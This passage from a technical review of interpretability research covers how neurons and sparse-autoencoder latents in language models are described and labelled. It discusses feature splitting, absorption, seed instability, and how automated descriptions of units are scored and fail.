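Finally, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and a second model used the descriptions to predict what the neurons would do. The second model could tell a passage that activates a neuron from random text 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, since even a description as vague as "places in the United States" would pick out most passages about Colorado. Simulation is a harder test, because the second model has to guess the activations themselves. Switching a neuron off makes the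 original model's predictions worse, and the researchers measured how much of this damage they could undo by using the guessed activations instead. For strong activations, the guesses undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The descriptions were also good enough for writing new texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Shone and Dunlap described neurons by their effect on the output. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This figure is a share of sampled cases, so it doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. A neuron could also add one concept with its positive pole and an unrelated one with its negative pole, without ever adding both at once.

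The three results measure different things, so one can't check Cammarata's 90% against Shone and Dunlap's 1%. They do support the same conclusion, and the agreement is stronger evidence because Shone and Dunlap worked at Anthropic while the other two studies came from Goodfire. The 90% figure has not yet been independently tested, but inneratom-ai announced a test in late November 2026 in which people or models will relabel the neurons.

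### Where one job ends and another begins

Any count of a neuron's jobs depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. His team's Titanic neuron fires strongly for the ship, and more weakly for stories of other voyages and for steam engines and other technology of the period. Readers could count this as one job with offshoots or as three jobs. The count also depends on how weak an activation can be and still be included, and on whether, for example, the same idiom in two languages is one thing or two. For the neurons he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, Cammarata puts the share that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%, though the samples were small.

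Some apparent extra functions were artefacts of the audit. The Titanic neuron seemed to fire in unrelated places, but in many of them the next word was "boat". The team's tool missed this link because it considered only the text before the activation. As with the John neuron, the triggers look unrelated until one considers what the neuron helps the model to write.

Cammarata doesn't think much depends on the exact number. He cares about why several things share a neuron, because a researcher would learn nothing from an arbitrary mixture but can study a family of related things. That is a reasonable view of the field's prospects, but it is less reassuring for someone who has to rely on a neuron's label. If a neuron is labeled "Titanic", a weak activation on a text about steam engines will mislead the reader, however natural the connection is.

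Tigges and colleagues try to avoid the problem by making a neuron's function primary and the similarity of its texts secondary. This helps because connections between neurons are easier to measure than similarity of meaning, but someone still has to decide how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode.

Naming a neuron only by its output also leaves out what activates it. "Promotes the word John" accurately describes the neuron's effect for both of its known triggers, but it doesn't distinguish a model that is discussing software from one that is discussing scripture. To explain why the model answered "John" to the question about the password tool, a researcher also needs to know what activated the neuron there. A complete description therefore includes both the neuron's triggers and its effect on the output, which a name is rarely long enough to cover.

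### Dependence on the text

Researchers can observe a neuron only on the texts they give the model. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the choice of texts is critical for the Goodfire studies, given what people want interpretability for. They want warning of behaviour that nobody has seen yet, and ordinary documents are the wrong place to look for it. The essay lists kinds of text that would make a better test:

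- invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words and phrases strung together
- rare tokens that are known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that training has given special weight
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

It also proposes a simple standard, which is that an explanation of the model's behaviour should be more informative than just reading the prompt.

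The texts that Tigges and colleagues generated are a partial answer. If texts written from a description produce stronger activations than any found in 10 billion tokens of existing text, the description captures something that holds beyond that sample. But such texts are designed around the known trigger and are unlikely to reveal a second, unrelated one. The same gap remained for the curve detectors. The 2.9% rise in prediction error has a similar limitation, because an average over ordinary text can hide serious damage to an ability that is seldom needed to predict that text.

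Mixture-of-experts models raise a further difficulty because a router decides which tokens each expert's neurons receive. inneratom-ai found that these neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. The result may not hold there, because that model's choice of expert depends much less on the token.

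### From single neurons to whole computations

Even if Cammarata's estimate is right and people can describe the job of nearly every neuron, it is unclear how much of a model's behaviour this would explain. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at less than 0.01%. Hilton also objects that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, and Potts objects that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Cammarata replied that some people have taken the claims too far and that the news is not a full solution.

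Hilton's and Cammarata's figures are compatible because they measure different things. One is the share of neurons whose function a person can recognise, and the other is the share of the model's workings that anyone can explain. Even someone who recognised the function of every neuron might not be able to explain how the neurons work together.

The number of neurons involved gives some idea of the distance between the two. inneratom-ai's measurements, which showed the Gemma 3 models needing a smaller share but a larger number of their neurons as they grow, covered 23 models in all. The number rose with size in every family of dense models, meaning those without separate experts:

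| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The families cover different size ranges, which probably explains part of the difference in the last column. inneratom-ai also revised the Goodfire result. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert's neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, compared with the 7.8% implied by the published figure. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%.

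These counts are far higher than the 200 neurons that were enough for subject-verb agreement, but the two experiments had very different requirements. Arora and colleagues measured only the contrast between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and kept every other neuron at its average value. Nearly all the model's other information about the sentence cancels out of that comparison. inneratom-ai set the unneeded neurons to zero and required the model to predict whole texts almost as well as before. A researcher with a narrow question can therefore hope to find a circuit small enough to read, but a full account of even one token is far longer. It would also be incomplete. If 3% of neurons could not be explained, as in Qwen3-32B, and these were as likely to be needed as the rest, a token in the largest Gemma model would involve about 8,600 unexplained neurons.

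Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, and that most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to the fact. A researcher who traces an answer will therefore find many contributions that each make sense. But these descriptions also leave out which contributions would have been enough alone, which matter only in combination, and which would take over if another failed.

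## Sparse autoencoders and the concepts they split, merge or miss

Describing neurons doesn't help with the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own and is where features are most likely to overlap. To find units there, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the stream's activations and interpret its learned directions, called latents. SAEs can find concepts nobody thought to look for. But training rewards an SAE for describing activations with few latents, and the description with the fewest latents often doesn't use the concepts a reader would expect.

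### Encoder, decoder and penalty

The encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list f, most of whose entries are zero. The decoder turns that list into an approximation of h:

f = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ in the basic version replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

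loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

A larger λ makes fewer latents active but worsens the reconstruction. One SAE for the small language model GPT-2 has 24,576 latents for a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and about 43 latents are active on a typical token. Designers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could lower the penalty without making fewer latents active, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

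Like a neuron, a latent has separate weights for when it activates (its row of E) and what it adds (its column of D). People usually name a latent after the texts that activate it, so the name describes only when it activates.

Treating a latent as a feature of the network requires assumptions that cannot be tested with the loss. The activations must be sums of directions, with only a few present at a time, and the network itself must use the sparsest accurate sum. Barez and colleagues note that classical results guarantee recovery of the true directions only if those directions hardly overlap. With more overlap, several sparse combinations can produce the same vector, and they think this is probably unavoidable in large language models.

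The basic penalty also pushes down the activations of latents that ought to be active, so a concept can look weaker than it is. Many newer designs avoid this, and some of them change what a latent's activation or silence means:

- A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. A latent can therefore be silent because k others were stronger, even if its concept is present. A BatchTopK SAE spreads this budget over a whole batch of inputs during training and uses a fixed threshold afterwards.
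- A Matryoshka SAE adds up the losses of several nested dictionaries, for instance the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000 and the full set. The early latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, so they tend to take on common, general concepts.
- A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output. Its latents stand for steps in the MLP's computation, whereas those of an ordinary SAE stand for the contents of one activation vector.

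### Splitting

As a dictionary grows, one general latent often splits into several specific ones. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three latents in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a similar pair in an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B. One latent activates on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that start with a capital "L". They detect such splits by building a small classifier for the concept out of latents. If adding one more latent raises the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03, they count that latent as part of a split.

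Splitting does little harm by itself, because the parts together still cover the concept. Someone who finds only the lowercase latent and names it "starts with L" has mislabeled it, but searching for the missing half will correct the error.

### Absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose that 100 tokens in a text start with S, and 10 of these are the word "short". An SAE with one latent for each concept activates the general latent 100 times and the specific one 10 times. It can save activations by building the "starts with S" direction into the "short" latent and silencing the general latent on that word:

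| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the "starts with S" latent | 100 | 90 |
| Activations of the "short" latent | 10 | 10 |
| Total activations | 110 | 100 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| S words that the "starts with S" latent misses | 0% | 10% |

Simple weights achieve this. Let s and t be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short". An ordinary S word has the activation s, and "short" has s + t. If the general latent reads along s − t and writes s, its readout is 1 for the ordinary word and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". The "short" latent reads along t and writes s + t, so the reconstruction is exact in both cases.

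Chanin and colleagues prove that partial absorption also lowers the sparsity penalty. If the "short" latent takes over a fraction δ of the general direction, the penalty in this example is proportional to 110 − 10δ, which falls until δ = 1. Their proof doesn't fix the length of the decoder directions. With the usual fixed length, the "short" latent has to activate at √2 (about 1.41) to write s + t. The total at full absorption is then 104.1 instead of 100, which is still below the 110 without absorption.

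The researchers confirmed the mechanism in a toy model with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. Absorption was partial when the child came with its parent 95% of the time, where the parent latent stayed active on the shared cases but at 0.67 instead of 1.

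To test SAEs on real models, Chanin and colleagues chose a task in which the right answer is known for every token. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters and prompted it for the first letter of a new word. They also trained a linear probe for each letter as a reference. In one SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection, latent 6510 looked like a "starts with S" detector and had an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the probe detected the letter there and the model could spell the word.

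Latent 1085, which activates on variants of "short", supplied the missing "starts with S" direction. It was only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe as latent 6510, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off damaged the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, switching it off made little difference, so the information about the first letter had been in that part of the latent.

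Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found it more often in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is conservative because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is only weakly active. They also stopped counting at layer 17, because by then attention has copied the letter to another token. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, avoids this limit by measuring how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes instead of switching latents off.

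The texts that most activate latent 6510 all contain words with S, so looking at them would never reveal the problem. The description is accurate whenever the latent is active but wrong in some cases where it is inactive. Changing the sparsity only trades one error for another. Sparse SAEs tended to learn first-letter latents that are usually right when active but miss many cases, while denser ones learned latents that miss fewer cases but activate wrongly more often.

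### Composite latents

The absorbing latent in this example stands for two concepts, and the same incentive can merge concepts that have no hierarchy between them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, but each description needs two of them, such as "blue" and "square". With nine latents, the SAE can have one for every combination and describe a blue square with a single activation. A larger dictionary therefore has room to replace the basic concepts with their combinations.

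To find out whether real latents are composites, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents to describe 49,152 directions from a GPT-2 SAE, and used about four latents per direction. It broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled latents from smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain something these parts don't capture.

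Too few latents cause a different kind of merging. If two concepts tend to occur together and the dictionary has no room for both, a latent that mixes them lowers the reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call this hedging in *SynthSAEBench* and point out that SAEs for language models are probably always too small to represent every feature. An SAE can therefore be small enough to hedge between some concepts and large enough to absorb or combine others.

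### Missing concepts and the unexplained remainder

Barez and colleagues estimate that up to 10–50% of the latents in a poorly tuned SAE are dead, meaning that they almost never activate. Bad starting weights or a strong penalty early in training can cause this, and designers revive dead latents by restarting them on inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Nobody will misread a latent that never activates, but it takes up space that a missing concept could have used. Duplicate latents also waste space, and they can mislead an experiment. If two latents carry the same concept, switching off one may have little effect, which makes the concept look unimportant.

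Even without these faults, ĥ isn't h. The difference is whatever the dictionary has failed to describe, and it shrinks slowly. These are figures from Leask and colleagues for SAEs on one layer of GPT-2:

| Latents | Active per token | Mean squared error | Prediction quality recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 44 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 24,576 | 43 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

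A dictionary 128 times the size of the smallest still leaves 42% as much error. The last column looks better partly because its zero point is a model with that layer's activations set to zero, which predicts very badly. Errors also add up when researchers replace many layers at once. Barez and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with transcoders that span several layers. The resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Researchers often add the reconstruction error back in so that the model behaves exactly as before, but part of the explanation is then an unlabelled vector.

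Leask and colleagues showed that some of the remainder consists of whole concepts. They moved latents one by one from an SAE with 1,536 latents into one with 768 and measured the error. Latents that resembled an existing one mostly made the reconstruction worse, because they added the same information twice. The 657 latents without a close counterpart tended to improve it. One of these activates on "make sure". When that phrase occurs, the smaller SAE's error rises by 0.59, twice as much as the larger SAE's.

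Leask and colleagues found evidence against researchers' hope that a big enough dictionary would yield canonical units, meaning a unique, complete set of units that cannot be broken down further. Small dictionaries left concepts out, and large ones contained many composites. The study covered only two language models and no very large SAEs. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist, but they see no sign that training larger SAEs will find them.

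### Training again from another random start

Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of them. Smaller SAEs trained on the much smaller model Pythia 160M shared 42%. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the others.

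The unshared latents score lower for interpretability on average, but many have clear meanings. One activates on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the closest latent in the other SAE activates on fragments inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model doesn't track such citations separately.

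Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found more agreement between runs. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their dictionaries had only 16,384 latents, and Paulo and Belrose had already found that smaller dictionaries agree more. Removing stable latents, those that reappeared in almost every run, did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents mostly concerned the surface of the text, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

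Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable latents are different ways of dividing up the same space. For example, suppose a concept varies within a plane. One SAE covers the plane with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reconstruct every point in the plane with at most two active latents. But each direction is 60° from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by the usual rule the two SAEs share no latents. The decoder directions of unstable latents do fall into similar subspaces from run to run. But these subspaces have an effective size of about 60% of all the dimensions, so identifying the subspace is far less informative than identifying the latent.

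### Tests with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial activations from directions they chose themselves. They used 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, including hierarchies and correlations, so that every assumption about linear, sparse features held by construction. They then used each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best. Matryoshka SAEs did best among the SAEs, with an F1 score of about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Linear probes, which had the advantage of labelled examples, reached 0.974. A design that chooses its latents one after another reconstructed the activations best but had poor latents.

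Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report far worse results in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They encoded 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE 3,200 latents. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. All four still explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE matched just three of them while explaining about 67% of the variance. TopK found nearly all of them.

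The two studies' results conflict less than these figures suggest. Korznikov and colleagues set a harder problem, because random directions typically overlap by 0.10 in their 100 dimensions, compared with less than 0.04 in the other study's 768. They also counted every feature the SAE missed, while the F1 score only covers the latents the SAE has, so an SAE can have mostly decent latents and still miss most features. Both studies found that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good latents.

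Korznikov and colleagues then compared SAEs trained on real language models with versions in which they had fixed or constrained part of the weights at random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge. Such similar results are a serious problem for the scores, but one of the baselines is less random than it sounds. Its decoder directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so they could turn by up to 37°. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, that is enough for a random direction to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. The baselines with a completely frozen encoder or decoder don't have this problem.

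Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the general quality scores in *SAEBench* and advises against using two of them. Both measure how switching off latents affects probes, and at some settings both scores got worse the longer an SAE trained. Most of the other scores were too noisy to rank similar SAEs. In a comparison of four variants of the Matryoshka design, only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

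### Attempts to repair absorption

The Matryoshka design reduces the training pressure toward absorption. If a nested dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent, that dictionary's error increases when the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short". The design does not reduce this pressure when both latents always appear in the same nested dictionaries.

*C2R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to a penalty that treats each input separately, and adds a term that encourages the SAE to choose latents consistently across inputs. It reports substantially less of both without a loss in reconstruction. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds a hierarchy into the dictionary. A word such as "short" fits awkwardly in a strict tree because it belongs under both "starts with S" and "adjective", so *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) uses more general graphs. *Subspace-Aware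 Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses subspaces instead of single directions and extends the absorption test from first letters to families of concepts.

The wider test is useful because a fix could work for spelling but fail for meaning. But Chanin left the absorption score out of the audit because it diagnoses one failure and doesn't measure general quality. It is therefore unclear how small a difference in absorption scores can be trusted, and training each design only once is unlikely to settle this. Gerasimov and colleagues address instability more directly. They collect latents from several runs and use those most likely to reappear to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructs activations about as well as an ordinary one.

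### People compare neurons and dictionary units

Despite these faults, dictionary units can be easier for people to understand than neurons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this with 481 participants and two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine contrasting ones, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. People can do this reliably only if the unit's images share a visible pattern.

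Participants did better with dictionary units than with neurons in all three experiments, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers. ResNet50 looked more interpretable than VGG16 only when the researchers compared dictionary units, apparently because ResNet50's concepts are spread over more neurons.

The result is based on 16,835 responses and is solid for what it measures, but it doesn't vindicate SAEs. The dictionary came from non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method that the researchers chose partly because it is more stable. The task also used only images near the top of each unit's range, so it would have missed an absorbed concept. Both networks are old image classifiers, which may have messier neurons than current language models.

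### Useful without being the network's own variables

Many researchers who document these failures still defend the method. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's latents as a pragmatically useful way to divide up activation space, not as a list of the features the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and picking the one that suits the task. On this view, an SAE with a latent for Einstein and another with latents for scientists and Germany can both be right.

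The defence works well for exploration. A latent that reliably activates on Supreme Court citations proves that the activations contain information about them, because the activations are the encoder's only input. It doesn't prove that the network uses this information, and SAEs trained on randomly initialised networks also produce latents with plausible descriptions. But a researcher can treat the latent as a hypothesis to test, and it matters little if training with another seed would have produced a different one. If the concept is already known, Barez and colleagues recommend considering supervised methods such as probes.

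Conclusions drawn from an inactive latent are much harder to defend. When latent 6510 is inactive, the word may still start with S, and the model may still represent that fact. To show that a model was not representing a concept, a researcher would have to check every latent that might have absorbed it, as well as the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

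## How units are given names and how the names are scored

Latents come without names, and there are too many for people to examine one by one, so researchers use language models to name most of them. A program collects texts that activate a unit, a language model describes what the texts have in common, and a second model, the judge, uses the description to predict when the unit will activate. The same procedure works for neurons and any other direction.

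### How a model writes a description

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) established this procedure by using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1, but the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4's descriptions improved when it generated counterexamples and revised each description based on the neuron's responses, though people still wrote better descriptions.

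Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made the procedure cheap enough to apply to whole dictionaries. They recorded where each latent activated in 10 million tokens of web text, then gave 40 excerpts per latent to Llama 3.1 70B. Each excerpt was 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. One latent activated in phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", and the model described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change. Describing a million latents this way would cost about $200. But the model can't describe a latent that never activates, and 15% of the latents in the larger of their dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B never activated on this text.

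The instructions given to the model affect how it describes a unit. Paulo and colleagues ask it for a short description, tell it that it needn't mention uninformative examples, and add, "Do not make lists of possible interpretations." A unit with two unrelated triggers will therefore tend to get a description of only one of them, or a vague description that covers both.

Newer systems let the describing model run experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) gives an agent tools for proposing, refining and ranking hypotheses about a latent by running code, and the agents that described neurons for Tigges and colleagues also ran their own experiments. An agent can write a text that should activate the unit if its hypothesis is right, then check whether it does. It can therefore find out that its hypothesis is wrong, which a model that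 sees only a fixed list of examples cannot do.

### Seven ways to score it

Researchers can test a description in several ways, but each misses something. AUROC, in the table, is the chance that a random text of the right kind gets a higher value than a random text of the wrong kind, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Procedure | Score | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The judge predicts the unit's activation on every token | Correlation with the true activations | False alarms, if the test has few ordinary passages |
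| Detection | The judge picks out the passages that activate the unit | Balanced accuracy | Which token activates the unit |
| Fuzzing | The judge decides whether marked tokens fit the description | Balanced accuracy | The context a token needs |
| Surprisal | A model measures how much the description helps it predict a passage | AUROC | Much of what human raters notice |
| Embedding | A small model compares the description with each passage | AUROC | Patterns of grammar and single words |
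| Generated inputs | A model writes texts that fit the description, and researchers run them through the network | AUROC or difference in mean activation | Triggers that the description leaves out |
| Intervention | Researchers activate the unit artificially, and a model compares the resulting text with the description | Gain in the description's log probability | What normally activates the unit |

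Simulation is the method that Bills and colleagues used. If a is the true activation on a token, s is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all tokens, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

Multiplying every simulated value by ten leaves r unchanged, so the judge only has to get the relative sizes right. Detection and fuzzing require only yes-or-no answers:

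balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating examples accepted + share of non-activating examples rejected)

Surprisal scoring gives each passage x the value log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀), where z is the description and z₀ is the placeholder "Various unrelated sentences". A good description should give higher values to passages that activate the unit than to passages that don't.

The same description can score very differently depending on the scoring method. Paulo and colleagues report that the description "verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 for fuzzing. A judge that sees a marked "is" can easily confirm that it is such a verb. The detection score was only 0.43, because nearly any passage contains such a verb and the description doesn't specify the contexts in which the latent activates. Another latent, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 for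 fuzzing and 0.19 for simulation. The judge could recognise a web address but couldn't predict which parts of it would activate the latent.

Human ratings of the descriptions correlated best with fuzzing scores (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60), detection (0.59), surprisal (0.34) and embedding (0.32). With Llama 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 latents costs about $600 to $700 by detection or fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. The lower cost probably explains much of the popularity of detection and fuzzing.

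### Rare units and false alarms

Paulo and colleagues tested each description on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. Ordinary text is nothing like this mixture, since most latents activate on less than 0.1% of it. Suppose a unit fires on one passage in 1,000, and a judge using its description recognises 95% of the passages that activate it and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 100,000 passages, the result is:

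| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Unit is silent | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

If a unit activates on about one passage in 1,000, and a judge using the unit's name flags 95% of those passages and 5% of the others, the judge's balanced accuracy is 0.95, but under 2% of the passages it flags activate the unit. For half of them to activate it, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A test with 100 non-activating passages is too small to establish a rate that low. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% would make no errors on the 100 passages 37% of the time, yet fewer than 9% of the passages it flagged in ordinary text would activate the unit.

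The judge may be causing the false alarms, but often the description is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a unit that activates on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" has perfect recall, because it covers every picture that activates the unit, but its precision is 0.5, because only half the animals activate it. "Dog" has perfect precision and a recall of 0.67. "Pet" is perfect on both measures, so recall alone can't distinguish it from "animal" and precision alone can't distinguish it from "dog".

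Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks for 18 scoring formulas. They took the correct labels for a unit and either deleted half of them at random or added as many wrong ones, which imitates a description that is too narrow or too broad. A sound score should drop in both cases, but only five, including correlation and F1, did so reliably. Balanced accuracy and AUROC failed on overly broad descriptions. For example, if a perfect description of the rare unit above grew to cover 200 passages instead of 100, its precision would fall from 1 to 0.5, but its balanced accuracy would fall only to 0.9995.

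Correlation passed when the test passages were a random sample, but failed when half of them were the passages that activated the unit most strongly. Bills and colleagues used a similar mixture of five top excerpts and five random ones for each neuron. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) show the consequence in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, using the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as activating on "2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance of that is 0.5%.

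One audit covered 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. It compared sentences generated to fit each description with sentences from a large corpus that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron activated on 64% of the phrases its description covered, and the description covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron. A neuron described as "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday, and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group, descriptions with higher simulation scores weren't more accurate.

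### Descriptions that fit only the sample

Many of these errors start with the choice of examples. The examples that activate a unit most strongly are an obvious choice, but they cover only a small part of its range. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent whose top examples all concern buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. With examples from the whole range, the description also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and its detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Sampling the whole range gave better scores on average, but not for every latent. For one about food and leftovers, it produced a meaningless description about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while the description based on top examples scored 0.89.

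Some current work, including *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), still relies on the top examples alone. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o names each latent and scores its interpretability from the same top examples. The researchers checked GPT-4o's ratings against human ones, but neither people nor models can spot a false alarm in a set of texts that all activate the unit. *DLM-Scope* (2026) uses a better mix of examples, adding weaker activations and random passages to the top ones.

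The source of the text matters just as much. The classic demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which tested neurons in BERT, an early transformer, on four collections of sentences. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Its top examples from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and bags. The neurons in the study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons: each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and sentences that lie close together there tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along any direction will therefore resemble each other, even if the direction has no single meaning.

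Scores are unstable too. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same latents while changing the corpus, the sample of examples, the describing model or the wording of the description. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents, where 1 is perfect. These are the results for two of the changes, with the first figure for the small model Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B:

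| Score | New sample from the same corpus | Same description, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.86, 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.82, 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.27 |

With a new sample, the ten latents that scored best by simulation or detection overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. The average over all latents barely changed, so a paper can report a stable average even though the scores of individual latents are close to random. Together, these choices also affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did, which casts doubt on comparisons between autoencoders from different papers.

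### Several descriptions for one unit

If a unit has several patterns, the obvious remedy is to allow several descriptions. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this in three steps:

1. Take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of the unit's activations.
2. Convert each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and sort the vectors into five clusters.
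3. Have a language model describe each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts.

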